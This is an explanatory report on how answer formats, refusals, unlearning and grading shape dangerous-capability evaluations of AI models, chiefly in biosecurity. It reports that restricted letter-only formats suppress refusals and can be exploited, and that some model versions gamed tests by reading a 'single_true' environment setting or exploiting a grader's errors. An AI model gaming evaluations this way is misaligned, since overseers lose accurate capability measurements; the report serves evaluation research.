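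The clearest finding is that refusal drops when a model is told to reply with only a letter. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in writing but chose correctly, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 when the model saw the options without reply instructions, and about 0.05 when it was told to reply with only a letter. Describing the task as multiple choice, without that instruction, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Qwen responded to the instruction in the same way. The options alone therefore do not suppress refusal, and a test that shows options but lets the model reply freely may still record many refusals. People can also exploit restricted formats deliberately, which gives developers another reason to test refusals in more than one format.

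### Models that refuse multiple-choice questions

Other models refuse even when a test asks for answers as letters. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of its tests covers laboratory work on especially dangerous human pathogens and is modelled on an earlier multiple-response test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%.

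These rates do not contradict the results for Llama and Qwen, because much else differed besides the format. The pathogen test concentrates on subjects that experts consider the most open to misuse, while the makers of WMDP removed sensitive questions. A model that reasons before answering may also have time to form a refusal before it picks any letters. The subject can matter more than the format, since GPT-5.4 refused only about 16% of the questions on a written SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge, less than half its rate on the pathogen test.

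Some refusals may come from separate filters, which companies often run to block dangerous requests, rather than from the model itself. These filters work regardless of whether the model would follow an instruction to answer with a letter. SecureBio notes that GPT-5.4's refusals on another test include blocks by such filters. The pre-release GPT-5.5 ran without its biological content filter, which may partly explain the fall from 35% to 0.1%.

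High refusal rates also make refusal-corrected scores hard to interpret. Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions it answered, but those were less than a tenth of the test and may have been easier than the rest. In tasks where GPT-5.5 used software tools, it sometimes refused and then gave part of the solution anyway. On one task, it earned marks even though every run contained a refusal. A program that gives no marks whenever it finds a refusal phrase would miss these partial solutions.

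### Choosing when every option is wrong

An instruction to give only a letter can also stop a model from pointing out that none of the options is right. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong options and told them to reply with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the right answer anyway. GPT-4o never passed and Claude 3 Opus passed 2.5% of the time, although both solved every sum when one of the options was right. A warning that the answer might be missing raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 0.1% to 99%, but GPT-4o's stayed below 1%.

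Models often got worse at this after alignment training, the further training that makes them helpful and safe. Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time as a base model and 16% after alignment. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41% to 0%. DeepSeekMath-7B was an exception. It fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning but reached 100% after a further round of alignment training.

Góral and colleagues interpret the falls as a loss of critical judgement, but the falls may partly reflect better instruction following. A base model passes the test if it ignores the instruction and just writes the sum, so a high score may only show that it follows instructions poorly. Scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.1 405B passed 42.5% of the time with the original prompt but averaged 80% over six versions. Letting models reason first also greatly improved their results.

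In a smaller trial, Góral and colleagues gave three models 50 practical questions on which every option was wrong or unsafe. GPT-4o declined to choose 88% of the time, and 68% when told it had to pick one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 96% and 82%. Both models, which are now old, declined less often when told to choose but still did so in most cases.

### What a score near chance means after unlearning

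Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove it, usually using text on the unwanted subject along with text the model should still handle well. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly to measure unlearning. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a plan.

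Their own method cut the score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A probe that tried to read the right answers from the model's activations did little better than chance, which is some evidence that the knowledge had gone. The researchers also spent hours trying to extract hazardous answers from a larger model treated the same way, but it produced only gibberish. They took this as a sign of robust unlearning, but it also suggests that the method had damaged the model's ability to write coherently about the subject. Such damage could lower a score to chance even if some of the knowledge remained.

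Damage to a model can also leave its multiple-choice score almost unchanged. Another unlearning method in the same comparison reduced Zephyr's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible, yet the model still chose the correct answer to 59.5% of the biology questions.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested both its choices and its written answers. Two well-known methods produced nearly the same scores on WMDP:

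| Method | Correct choices on WMDP | Written answers implying the reference answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO (makes the unwanted text less probable) | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| RMU (scrambles activations on the unwanted text) | 27% | 16% | 60% |

Before unlearning, 70% of Llama's written answers implied the reference answer. RMU and NPO look equally successful by multiple choice, but RMU left more of the unwanted knowledge and NPO did more general harm. NPO made all four answer letters about equally unlikely, and the model's most likely output was malformed text. RMU changed how the letters ranked but left their probabilities closer to the original. On one question, both unlearned models switched from the right option to the same wrong one, and neither could write a meaningful answer.

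Methods that teach a model to say "I don't know" resemble refusal training. As a group, they left models with higher multiple-choice scores on WMDP than the other methods did. Yet one of them, IDK+AP, cut the share of written answers that implied the reference answer from 70% to 7%. A tester who used only written answers could mistake this learned response for missing knowledge.

### Restoring the score

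One way to tell whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge or only disrupted its answering is to train the model briefly on something else. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after it. Training on just five examples of material the model was meant to keep brought the score back to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of what the model needed for the test must have survived.

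Feng and colleagues warn that this kind of recovery can mislead too. They trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, and it improved on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model choose. Longer retraining might therefore raise a model's score by teaching it such patterns, without recovering the removed knowledge.

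Recovery also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. After retraining, unlearned models regained most of their original accuracy when scored by the most probable letter, but not when scored by the probability of each option's text. The difference was clearest for NPO. In another experiment, an optimised string of text placed before each question raised an unlearned model's score to 53.9% by letter, but only to 26.3% when it wrote out its answers. The string itself may account for some of the gain, because Feng and colleagues built a similar one that raised an ordinary model's letter score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that researchers report results in several formats before calling knowledge removed.

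### Why the score may stay above chance

Even perfect removal would not always bring a WMDP score down to 25%. Some of the questions test harmless knowledge that a developer would want to keep. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 work on unlearning, the researchers judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions were not dangerous. If a model guessed on the other 108 and kept its original accuracy of 58% on those 20, it would score

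$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

If it got all 20 right, it would score about 37%. The text supplied for unlearning may also lack knowledge that the questions require. *SHRED* (2026) searched this text for distinctive words from the right answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore remove everything in the supplied text, and the model could still answer test questions that the text doesn't cover.

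Clues in the options can also raise scores. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, with no knowledge of biology. A score of 40% after unlearning could therefore come from hazardous knowledge, harmless knowledge, clues or a combination.

### Models that never saw the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology by filtering their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used the same filter in that stage but let a classifier restore documents that looked harmless in the final stage.

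O'Brien and colleagues also changed the test to reduce the effect of clues in the answer options. They gave three other models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, so the researchers removed those and kept the other 868. For a separate version, they dropped 197 questions from the full set that made no sense without visible options, and scored the remaining 1,076 with the cloze version of likelihood scoring, which leaves the options out of the prompt.

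| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 clue-prone questions | Remaining 868 | 1,076 without visible options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The full test may overstate how much hazardous knowledge the filtered models kept. They did best on the clue-prone questions, and they scored about what guessing would give when they could not compare the options. Clues may also have helped them score 34% to 35% on the remaining 868 questions, since the published totals imply that the three models that saw only the options would have scored between 27% and 34% on those questions. Ordinary biology, which the filter left in the training text, could have helped as well.

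The near-chance scores without visible options are good evidence of missing knowledge, but the test was not very sensitive. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the method could have missed some knowledge in the filtered models. The test also did not require the models to write their own answers.

Low scores could instead mean that filtering had removed too many practice questions and left the models unfamiliar with multiple choice. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, which they had filtered to remove the relevant biology. The unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the score of the model with the weaker filter rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The difference between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

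Further training provided the strongest evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because knowledge a model has but cannot use is much easier to restore than knowledge it never learned. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of unwanted subjects. The filtered models were also far more resistant than models with such safeguards to training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology.

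Some results still depended on how the models were tested. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models false documents about hazardous biology, expecting the errors to lower their scores further, but the scores often rose. False documents should not teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological language made the models better at using clues. Filtering also did not stop models from answering when a passage in the prompt contained the answer, so a low score without such a passage is weak evidence of how a model would perform if it could search the web.

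How well these results apply to larger models is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether models that learn more from each document will need stricter filters, and whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless text. A multiple-choice test could overstate how dangerous such a model is if the model had only become better at finding clues.

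## Formats used in tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies that build leading AI models usually test them for dangerous capabilities before release and describe the results in documents called system cards. Biology tests show the variety of formats most clearly, ranging from multiple-choice questions to work in a simulated laboratory.

### OpenAI's question tests

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), from June, covers a model for biological research that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI labels two of its question tests open-ended, one closed-ended and one multi-select. In the open-ended tests, the model writes a short answer. The closed-ended test is ordinary multiple choice, and "multi-select" means multiple response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports results on four tests of the same kinds, with thresholds based on how well human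 experts did:

| Test | Format | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short written answer | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice, four options | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple response | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |

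The last column is an upper bound, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The refusal-corrected score instead leaves those questions out.

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these as short-answer questions to make the test harder and more realistic. A scientist whose experiment has failed has no list of fixes guaranteed to include the right one. Such a list would also help a model narrow down which steps might contain the error.

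Removing the options can make a question ambiguous, but the 19 scientists who set the expert threshold also took the written version, so any ambiguity should have lowered their scores too. Ho and Berg (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They point out that the errors are artificial and that someone planning harm could look up the correct procedure.

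TroubleshootingBench largely avoids that objection by using procedures that are not available online. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. For each of the 52 procedures, they wrote three questions that each introduce a subtle or realistic mistake and describe what went wrong as a result. Other experts then reviewed the questions. The benchmark is meant to test tacit knowledge, which people gain from doing laboratory work and rarely write down.

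GPT-6 Astra fell short of the expert threshold on ProtocolQA but passed it on TroubleshootingBench. Both tests require written answers, so the written format alone does not explain its low score on ProtocolQA. The thresholds are also imprecise. Each is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is roughly the fourth-highest of 19 scores on ProtocolQA and the second- or third-highest of 12 on TroubleshootingBench. One or two unusually good experts could have moved either threshold by several points.

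OpenAI set the multiple-choice threshold of 80% by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and scoring those answers as if one person had given them. Answers chosen by vote often score higher than most of the voters do individually, so passing this threshold is probably harder than matching a typical expert. GPT-6 Astra passes only after an adjustment for refusals. Assuming that every refusal was scored as zero, leaving out the refused questions would give it a score of about 86%.

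### The arithmetic of multiple response

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each describes a practical laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The test uses exact matching, the all-or-nothing scoring described earlier, so a model that misjudges one statement out of ten gets no credit for the question. This makes the guessing rate much lower than the 25% a reader might expect from OpenAI's September card, which labels the test "MCQ" (multiple-choice question). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same scoring rule for an updated version of the test.

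Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then passes a question with *k* statements with probability *p*ᵏ:

| Statements per question | Blind guessing (*p* = 50%) | *p* = 80% | *p* = 90% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 41.0% | 65.6% | 81.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.2% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

Exact matching gives credit only for getting every statement in a question right, so a model that judges 90% of statements correctly passes only 53% of six-statement questions. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. If every question had six statements, those scores would mean the model judged about 90% of statements correctly and the experts about 78%. Exact matching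 would then turn a 12-point difference in judging statements into a 30-point difference in the final score.

These conversions are rough, because a model's errors tend to cluster on hard questions. A model that judged every statement correctly on half of the questions, and 80% of statements on the other half, would also average 90%. But it would pass 63% of questions, not 53%. Without the assumption of independence, an exact-match score *s* only limits the share of statements judged correctly, *m*, to a range:

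$$s \le m \le 1 - \frac{1-s}{k}$$

If a question counts as correct only when the model judges all six of its statements correctly, a model that scores 52% may have judged anywhere from 52% to 92% of the statements correctly. The share is 52% if the model gets every statement wrong on the questions it fails, and 92% if it makes just one mistake on each of them. Testers could remove this uncertainty by also reporting that share.

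A model that scores near 50% therefore most likely classifies the large majority of statements about practical virology correctly but makes at least one mistake on about half of the questions. Random guessing would pass fewer than 2% of six-statement questions. The score understates the model's usefulness in one respect, because a person with a failed experiment may need only the most likely cause, which the model might identify even when it misclassifies a less important statement. But in practice nobody gives the model a list of statements, and it may fail to generate a cause that it would identify correctly in a list.

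Exact matching also magnifies errors in the answer key. If the question writers had mislabelled 2% of the statements, a perfect answer would be marked wrong on about 11% of six-statement questions. Ho and Berg note that some of the virology questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement. In 2025, Anthropic described the test as saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, because models had outscored human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and faulty questions were unlikely to account for the rest. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports their view, giving a later refusal-corrected score of about 61%.

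That model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts. If clues in the statements had greatly inflated the original score, the new one should have been lower. The comparison is not conclusive, because the set of questions also changed, from 322 to 279. Removing faulty questions would raise scores, which could hide the effect of removing clues.

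SecureBio designed the test so that testers could also use its questions as ordinary multiple choice or with written answers. According to Ho and Berg, models scored lower on multiple response than on either of the other formats, although they usually score higher when selecting answers than when writing them. Strict scoring is a likely reason, because a model must judge every statement correctly, including minor ones.

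### Written answers and their graders

World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know well. The model writes its answers, and testers grade them with a rubric. In April, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the biologists with PhDs who took the test averaged less than 14%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a later model's score as 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That would put GPT-5.5 at roughly 59%, so either the model improved after the April test or the testing conditions changed.

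GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the virology test as on World Class Bio, but the questions differ, so the similar scores don't show that its format gap is zero. A model that scores near 50% on a written test may also have partial knowledge that the score doesn't reflect. If each answer had to meet five separate criteria and a model met each one 88% of the time, it would pass about 53% of the questions.

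Models can rank quite differently on the two tests. Reflection compared its open model, Beam, with 12 others. Beam tied for third on the text-only virology questions, with 52%, but came eighth on World Class Bio, with 37.9%. Kimi K3 led on World Class Bio with 47.9%, but at least four models beat it on the virology questions. The format may be part of the reason, but the tests also cover different subjects, virology and rare specialist knowledge, and a model could easily be better at one than the other.

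Experts need a lot of time to grade answers against rubrics by hand. RAND, a public policy research organisation, built an early automated alternative. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and used another model to grade the instructions against rubrics. Initial checks suggested that the grader was as good as human experts, but the researchers said its accuracy needed more rigorous study. The best models tested were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are both now old.

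For World Class Bio, Reflection used a jury of three open models. Each juror compared the answer with the rubric and a reference explanation, and the majority decided whether it was right. Even with a reference, jurors that share a weakness can make the same mistake. Even letter answers caused some trouble, because the instructions used a word beginning with a dollar sign to show where the letters should go, and some models copied the sign into their replies. Reflection removed it because the grading program would otherwise have treated those answers as missing.

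### The same questions in two formats

Most of these tests use a single format, so they cannot be used to calculate a format gap. An exception is RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models with web access could choose suitable software for biological work. Of its 61 questions, 32 are about a software function in isolation, such as predicting protein structures, and 29 describe a design goal that carries some risk of misuse. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered every question three times in each format.

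In the multiple-choice version, the model had to pick one of 53 programs, listed by name without descriptions. Several could be acceptable. In the written version, it had to name a program itself. That answer counted as right if it matched one of the accepted options, or if biologists on the team judged another program suitable and specific enough for the task.

On the 32 questions about functions, six of the seven models scored above 80% in multiple choice. Every model scored slightly lower when they wrote their answers, though many were still at or near 80%. On the 29 questions about design goals, scores were lower in both formats and again generally higher in multiple choice. Refusals and blocks by external filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly all the questions also did worse. The added context did not necessarily cause the rest of the drop, because the two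 sets contain different questions.

Guessing cannot explain much of the advantage from seeing the options. A blind guess among 53 programs succeeds about 2% of the time when one is acceptable, and about 9% when five are. Ruling out wrong options is also harder with 53 names and no descriptions than with four full answers. This may be why the gap was much smaller than in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, where chatbots with web search lost about 16 points without options. Some of the RAND questions also had more than one good answer, which makes it easier to write an acceptable one.

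Differences in grading may have hidden part of the gap. Written answers could get credit for a suitable program that was not on the list, so the written scores might have been lower if Lee and colleagues had accepted only the listed programs. The result is still good evidence that models with web search do not need a list of options for this kind of question.

The RAND team also had the models operate two of the programs. In one task, a model had to navigate the program's files, reproduce a published calculation and report the correct total to within 0.01. Most models that attempted this task succeeded on some tries but not all, and a single mistake often caused a failure. A multiple-choice or written question about which program to use would not have revealed these failures.

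### How much testing uses closed questions

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests and counted how many tests were closed-ended question sets that a program could grade. These made up four of ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The numbers of tests are so small that adding one open-ended test would have lowered OpenAI's share from 50% to 40%. The companies have since released newer models, so the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not show what those companies do now.

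OpenAI's share of closed-ended tests has since fallen to a quarter. Of the eight biological tests that it kept in its September 2026 card, only two, the multiple-choice and multiple-response sets, fit Ho and Berg's definition. The share fell because OpenAI added other kinds of test, while the number of closed-ended tests stayed the same.

Ho and Berg's main conclusion is that closed-ended tests are more informative when models do badly. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. They found the virology test more informative than ProtocolQA or WMDP because it covers practical knowledge relevant to the risk, but they doubted that a good score on it showed how much a model would help an amateur. They concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that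 models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but could not rule it out. They therefore considered Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 largely justified.

A low score is more reassuring in some formats than in others. A model that judges 80% of statements correctly would pass only about a quarter of questions that require judging six statements correctly, even though it knows a good deal about the subject. A low score in ordinary multiple choice is stronger evidence of missing knowledge if the model handles answer letters well and does not refuse. Ho and Berg's argument also assumes that the tester made a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. They note that system cards often omit details of that effort.

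### From questions to predictions and tasks

OpenAI uses its four question tests to decide whether a model reaches its High level, at which it could help a novice create a known threat. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI has moved away from both written questions and lists of options for that level.

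One earlier test showed a model five similar proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model was not told this. OpenAI had removed obvious clues by choosing proteins that all looked promising to standard prediction software. A model that knew there was one right answer could guess it 20% of the time. A model that didn't know, and picked a random group of one or more proteins, would be exactly right about 3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored zero, so they probably often picked several proteins or none. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out that only one protein would bind, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI gave this flaw as one of its reasons for retiring the test.

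OpenAI also retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences and another program predicted how well the designs would work. A model could score well by exploiting that program's mistakes. Any written test graded by another model has the same weakness, which gets harder to detect as models improve.

The replacements ask models to predict unpublished laboratory measurements. In one, the model receives results for about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein and predicts how the others affect the protein's activity. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60. The test needs no distractors or rubric because predictions are compared with the measured results. Its weak point is the threshold, which OpenAI based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts rather than on experts' scores on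 the test.

These changes carried over into later cards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) keeps the four question tests and replaces the two older design tests with four prediction tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge each risk level from those it includes for information.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new tests from the November card, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely it is that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. This is a form of verification that produces a probability instead of a verdict. The test uses just 21 unpublished results, so it can measure a model's ability only roughly. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy separately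 from their originality. In the third test, the research group Sequitur measures how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out in simulation, using harmless organisms.

SecureBio uses tasks as well as question tests. In one task, a model has to rebuild a published AI tool for biology using only the scientific papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, so a model can outperform the tool it is rebuilding. A question test cannot measure this because its highest possible score is a complete match with the answer key.

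In cybersecurity, most tests ask the model to carry out a task, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. In ExploitGym, for example, a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a secret code, and a second model confirms that it used the intended weakness. Blind guessing doesn't raise the score, but the scoring rule still affects results. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, whereas ExploitBench gives credit for up to 16 steps towards a full attack. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can analyse software without its source code, counts a task as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. With four attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Remembering known flaws can also inflate scores. On one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.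 OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

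## Choosing a format for a safety decision

A developer can use a dangerous-capability test to rule a danger out, by concluding that the model lacks the capability, or to rule it in, by concluding that the model has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers state which scores would support each conclusion, preferably before they run the test. The right format depends on which conclusion the developer wants to draw, because a score can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

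### Weighing the two errors

A mistaken rule-out misses a real danger, while a mistaken rule-in puts safeguards on a harmless model. In biology, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the first error costs far more. Suppose it costs *m* times as much, and *p* is the probability that the model has the capability. Safeguards are then worth applying when *pm* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

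$$p > \frac{1}{m+1}$$

If missing a danger is 49 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards unless the probability is below 2%.

A low score may not bring the probability down that far. Suppose the developer starts with a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and 80% of harmless models score low on the test, but so do 10% of dangerous ones. After a low score, the chance is (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 5%. To get below 2%, the test would have to give low scores to fewer than about 4% of dangerous models. A test meant to rule out danger must therefore rarely give dangerous models low scores, even if it often gives harmless models high scores.

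### Ruling a danger out

The argument from a low score to safety has three steps:

1. A model that could give dangerous help would know most of what the questions cover.
2. A model that knew this would score well in the format used.
3. The test brought out the best performance the model could give.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, combines the first two steps into one condition. The test tasks are adequate only if a model's failure on them implies that the danger is not a concern.

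The first step can fail in any format, because the questions may cover the wrong things. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example model report in which about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would not use. An average can also hide a high score on the relevant topics. A model that scores 90% on the relevant third of a test and 15% on the rest averages only 40%. Reporting scores by topic would reveal the difference.

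Ordinary multiple choice is the safest format for the second step, because choosing from a list is usually easier than helping someone without one. In the invented report, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, therefore counts as strong evidence against the capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and leads to more tests. The main objection is that some models handle answer letters badly. A tester can check for this by asking harmless questions in the same format on a subject the model is known to understand.

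A low score is less reassuring in the other formats, because all-or-nothing marking can hide partial knowledge and a single written answer can miss a correct one that the model ranks second or third. A tester can reduce both problems by reporting the share of statements the model judges correctly and counting a written question as passed if any of several samples is correct.

The third step can also fail in any format. SecureBio warns that a rule-out is only as good as the effort to bring out the model's abilities. For example, a model that could choose correctly on 70% of the questions but refuses a random fifth of them scores 56%, so the 60% rule would wrongly clear it. The tester can avoid this by using a version of the model without refusal training or by counting every refusal as a right answer.

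*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard that requires the model to still fail after training on the test tasks. Such training might only teach the model to spot clues in the options, which could raise its score without giving it any new ability. When the test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, that would cause a false alarm, which is a less serious error than missing a real ability.

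Ruling out dangers this way gets harder as models improve, because a low score is the strongest evidence of safety when the test is easy, and strong models pass easy tests. Ho and Berg found that models had rapidly saturated all the publicly described biology benchmarks in their review. Harder tests can distinguish between strong models again, but failing them is weaker evidence of safety.

### Establishing that a danger is present

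To establish that a model is dangerous, a developer has to show that the model could not have reached its score without the relevant knowledge, that a user could extract that knowledge, and that having it would make a real difference.

A high multiple-choice score does not establish the first point, because the model may have eliminated wrong answers or used clues in the options. The score shows only that the developer cannot rule out the danger, which is still useful to know.

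A high multiple-response score is better evidence, because guessing rarely succeeds. But the test supplies all the ideas, and the model only judges them. Judging ideas could help a skilled user who has several and wants to know which are sound. The score is weaker evidence that the model could help a novice, who may have no ideas to judge.

A high written score meets the first two conditions best, since the model produced the answers itself. It could still come from a lenient grader, so the tester should check the grading. No question test can meet the third condition, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone do it. Only tasks and trials with people can measure that help.

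### One threshold, several scores

Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards when a model scores at least 50%, and one model gets the following results on the same subject (all the numbers are invented):

| Way of scoring | Score | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, raw | 70% | Yes |
| Four options, corrected for guessing | 60% | Yes |
| Multiple response | 45% | No |
| Written, refusals count as wrong | 35% | No |
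| Written, refusals left out | 44% | No |
| Written, refusals count as right | 55% | Yes |

The model refused 20% of the written questions, so the refusal-corrected score is 0.35/0.80, or about 44%. With six statements per question and independent errors, even the seemingly low multiple-response score would mean that the model judged about 88% of the statements correctly.

To rule the capability out, the developer should use the scores that make the model look most capable, and the 60% and 55% scores are both too high to do so. To rule it in, the developer should use the scores that are hardest to earn without the capability, and these are too low. The tests therefore settle neither question. A developer that ran only one format would probably have reached a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports.

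Taking the threshold from human experts does not solve the problem unless the experts took the same test in the same format. Suppose experts score 75% with four options, 25% on multiple response and 40% in writing:

| Format | Model | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 70% | 75% | Experts higher by 5 points |
| Multiple response | 45% | 25% | Model higher by 20 points |
| Written, refusals left out | 44% | 40% | Model higher by 4 points |

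The model would appear 30 points ahead of the experts if its four-option score were compared with their written score, and 40 points behind if its raw written score of 35% were compared with their four-option score. No fixed conversion can correct such comparisons, because changing the format affects people and models differently. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the question format and any differences between the tests given to people and to the model. That description should also include time limits and internet access.

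### Whether test scores predict help to people

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested which scores best predict how well people do with a model's help. They had 650 online workers answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, partly alone and partly while chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both now old. They also tested the models alone on the same 396 questions. The models' scores differed from those of the people using them by an average of 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 points when the models saw the same options but could reply freely.

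Freer replies were a better guide to how accurate people would be when using the model, although this was still selection, since the models saw the options. They predicted results on single questions poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.45 between the model's accuracy on a question and that of people using it. GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. People often left information out of their messages, which hurt the stronger model, but they also caught some mistakes, which helped the weaker one.

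### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied uplift directly in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and compared their work with and without access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Everyone could search the internet. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and film answered the question tests, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one coding or design task in one condition. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

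Three of the eight tests used multiple response. The others included multiple choice, short written answers and longer tasks. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight. Some of the results were:

| Test | Format | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
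| One coding task from ABC-Bench | Task | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not tested |
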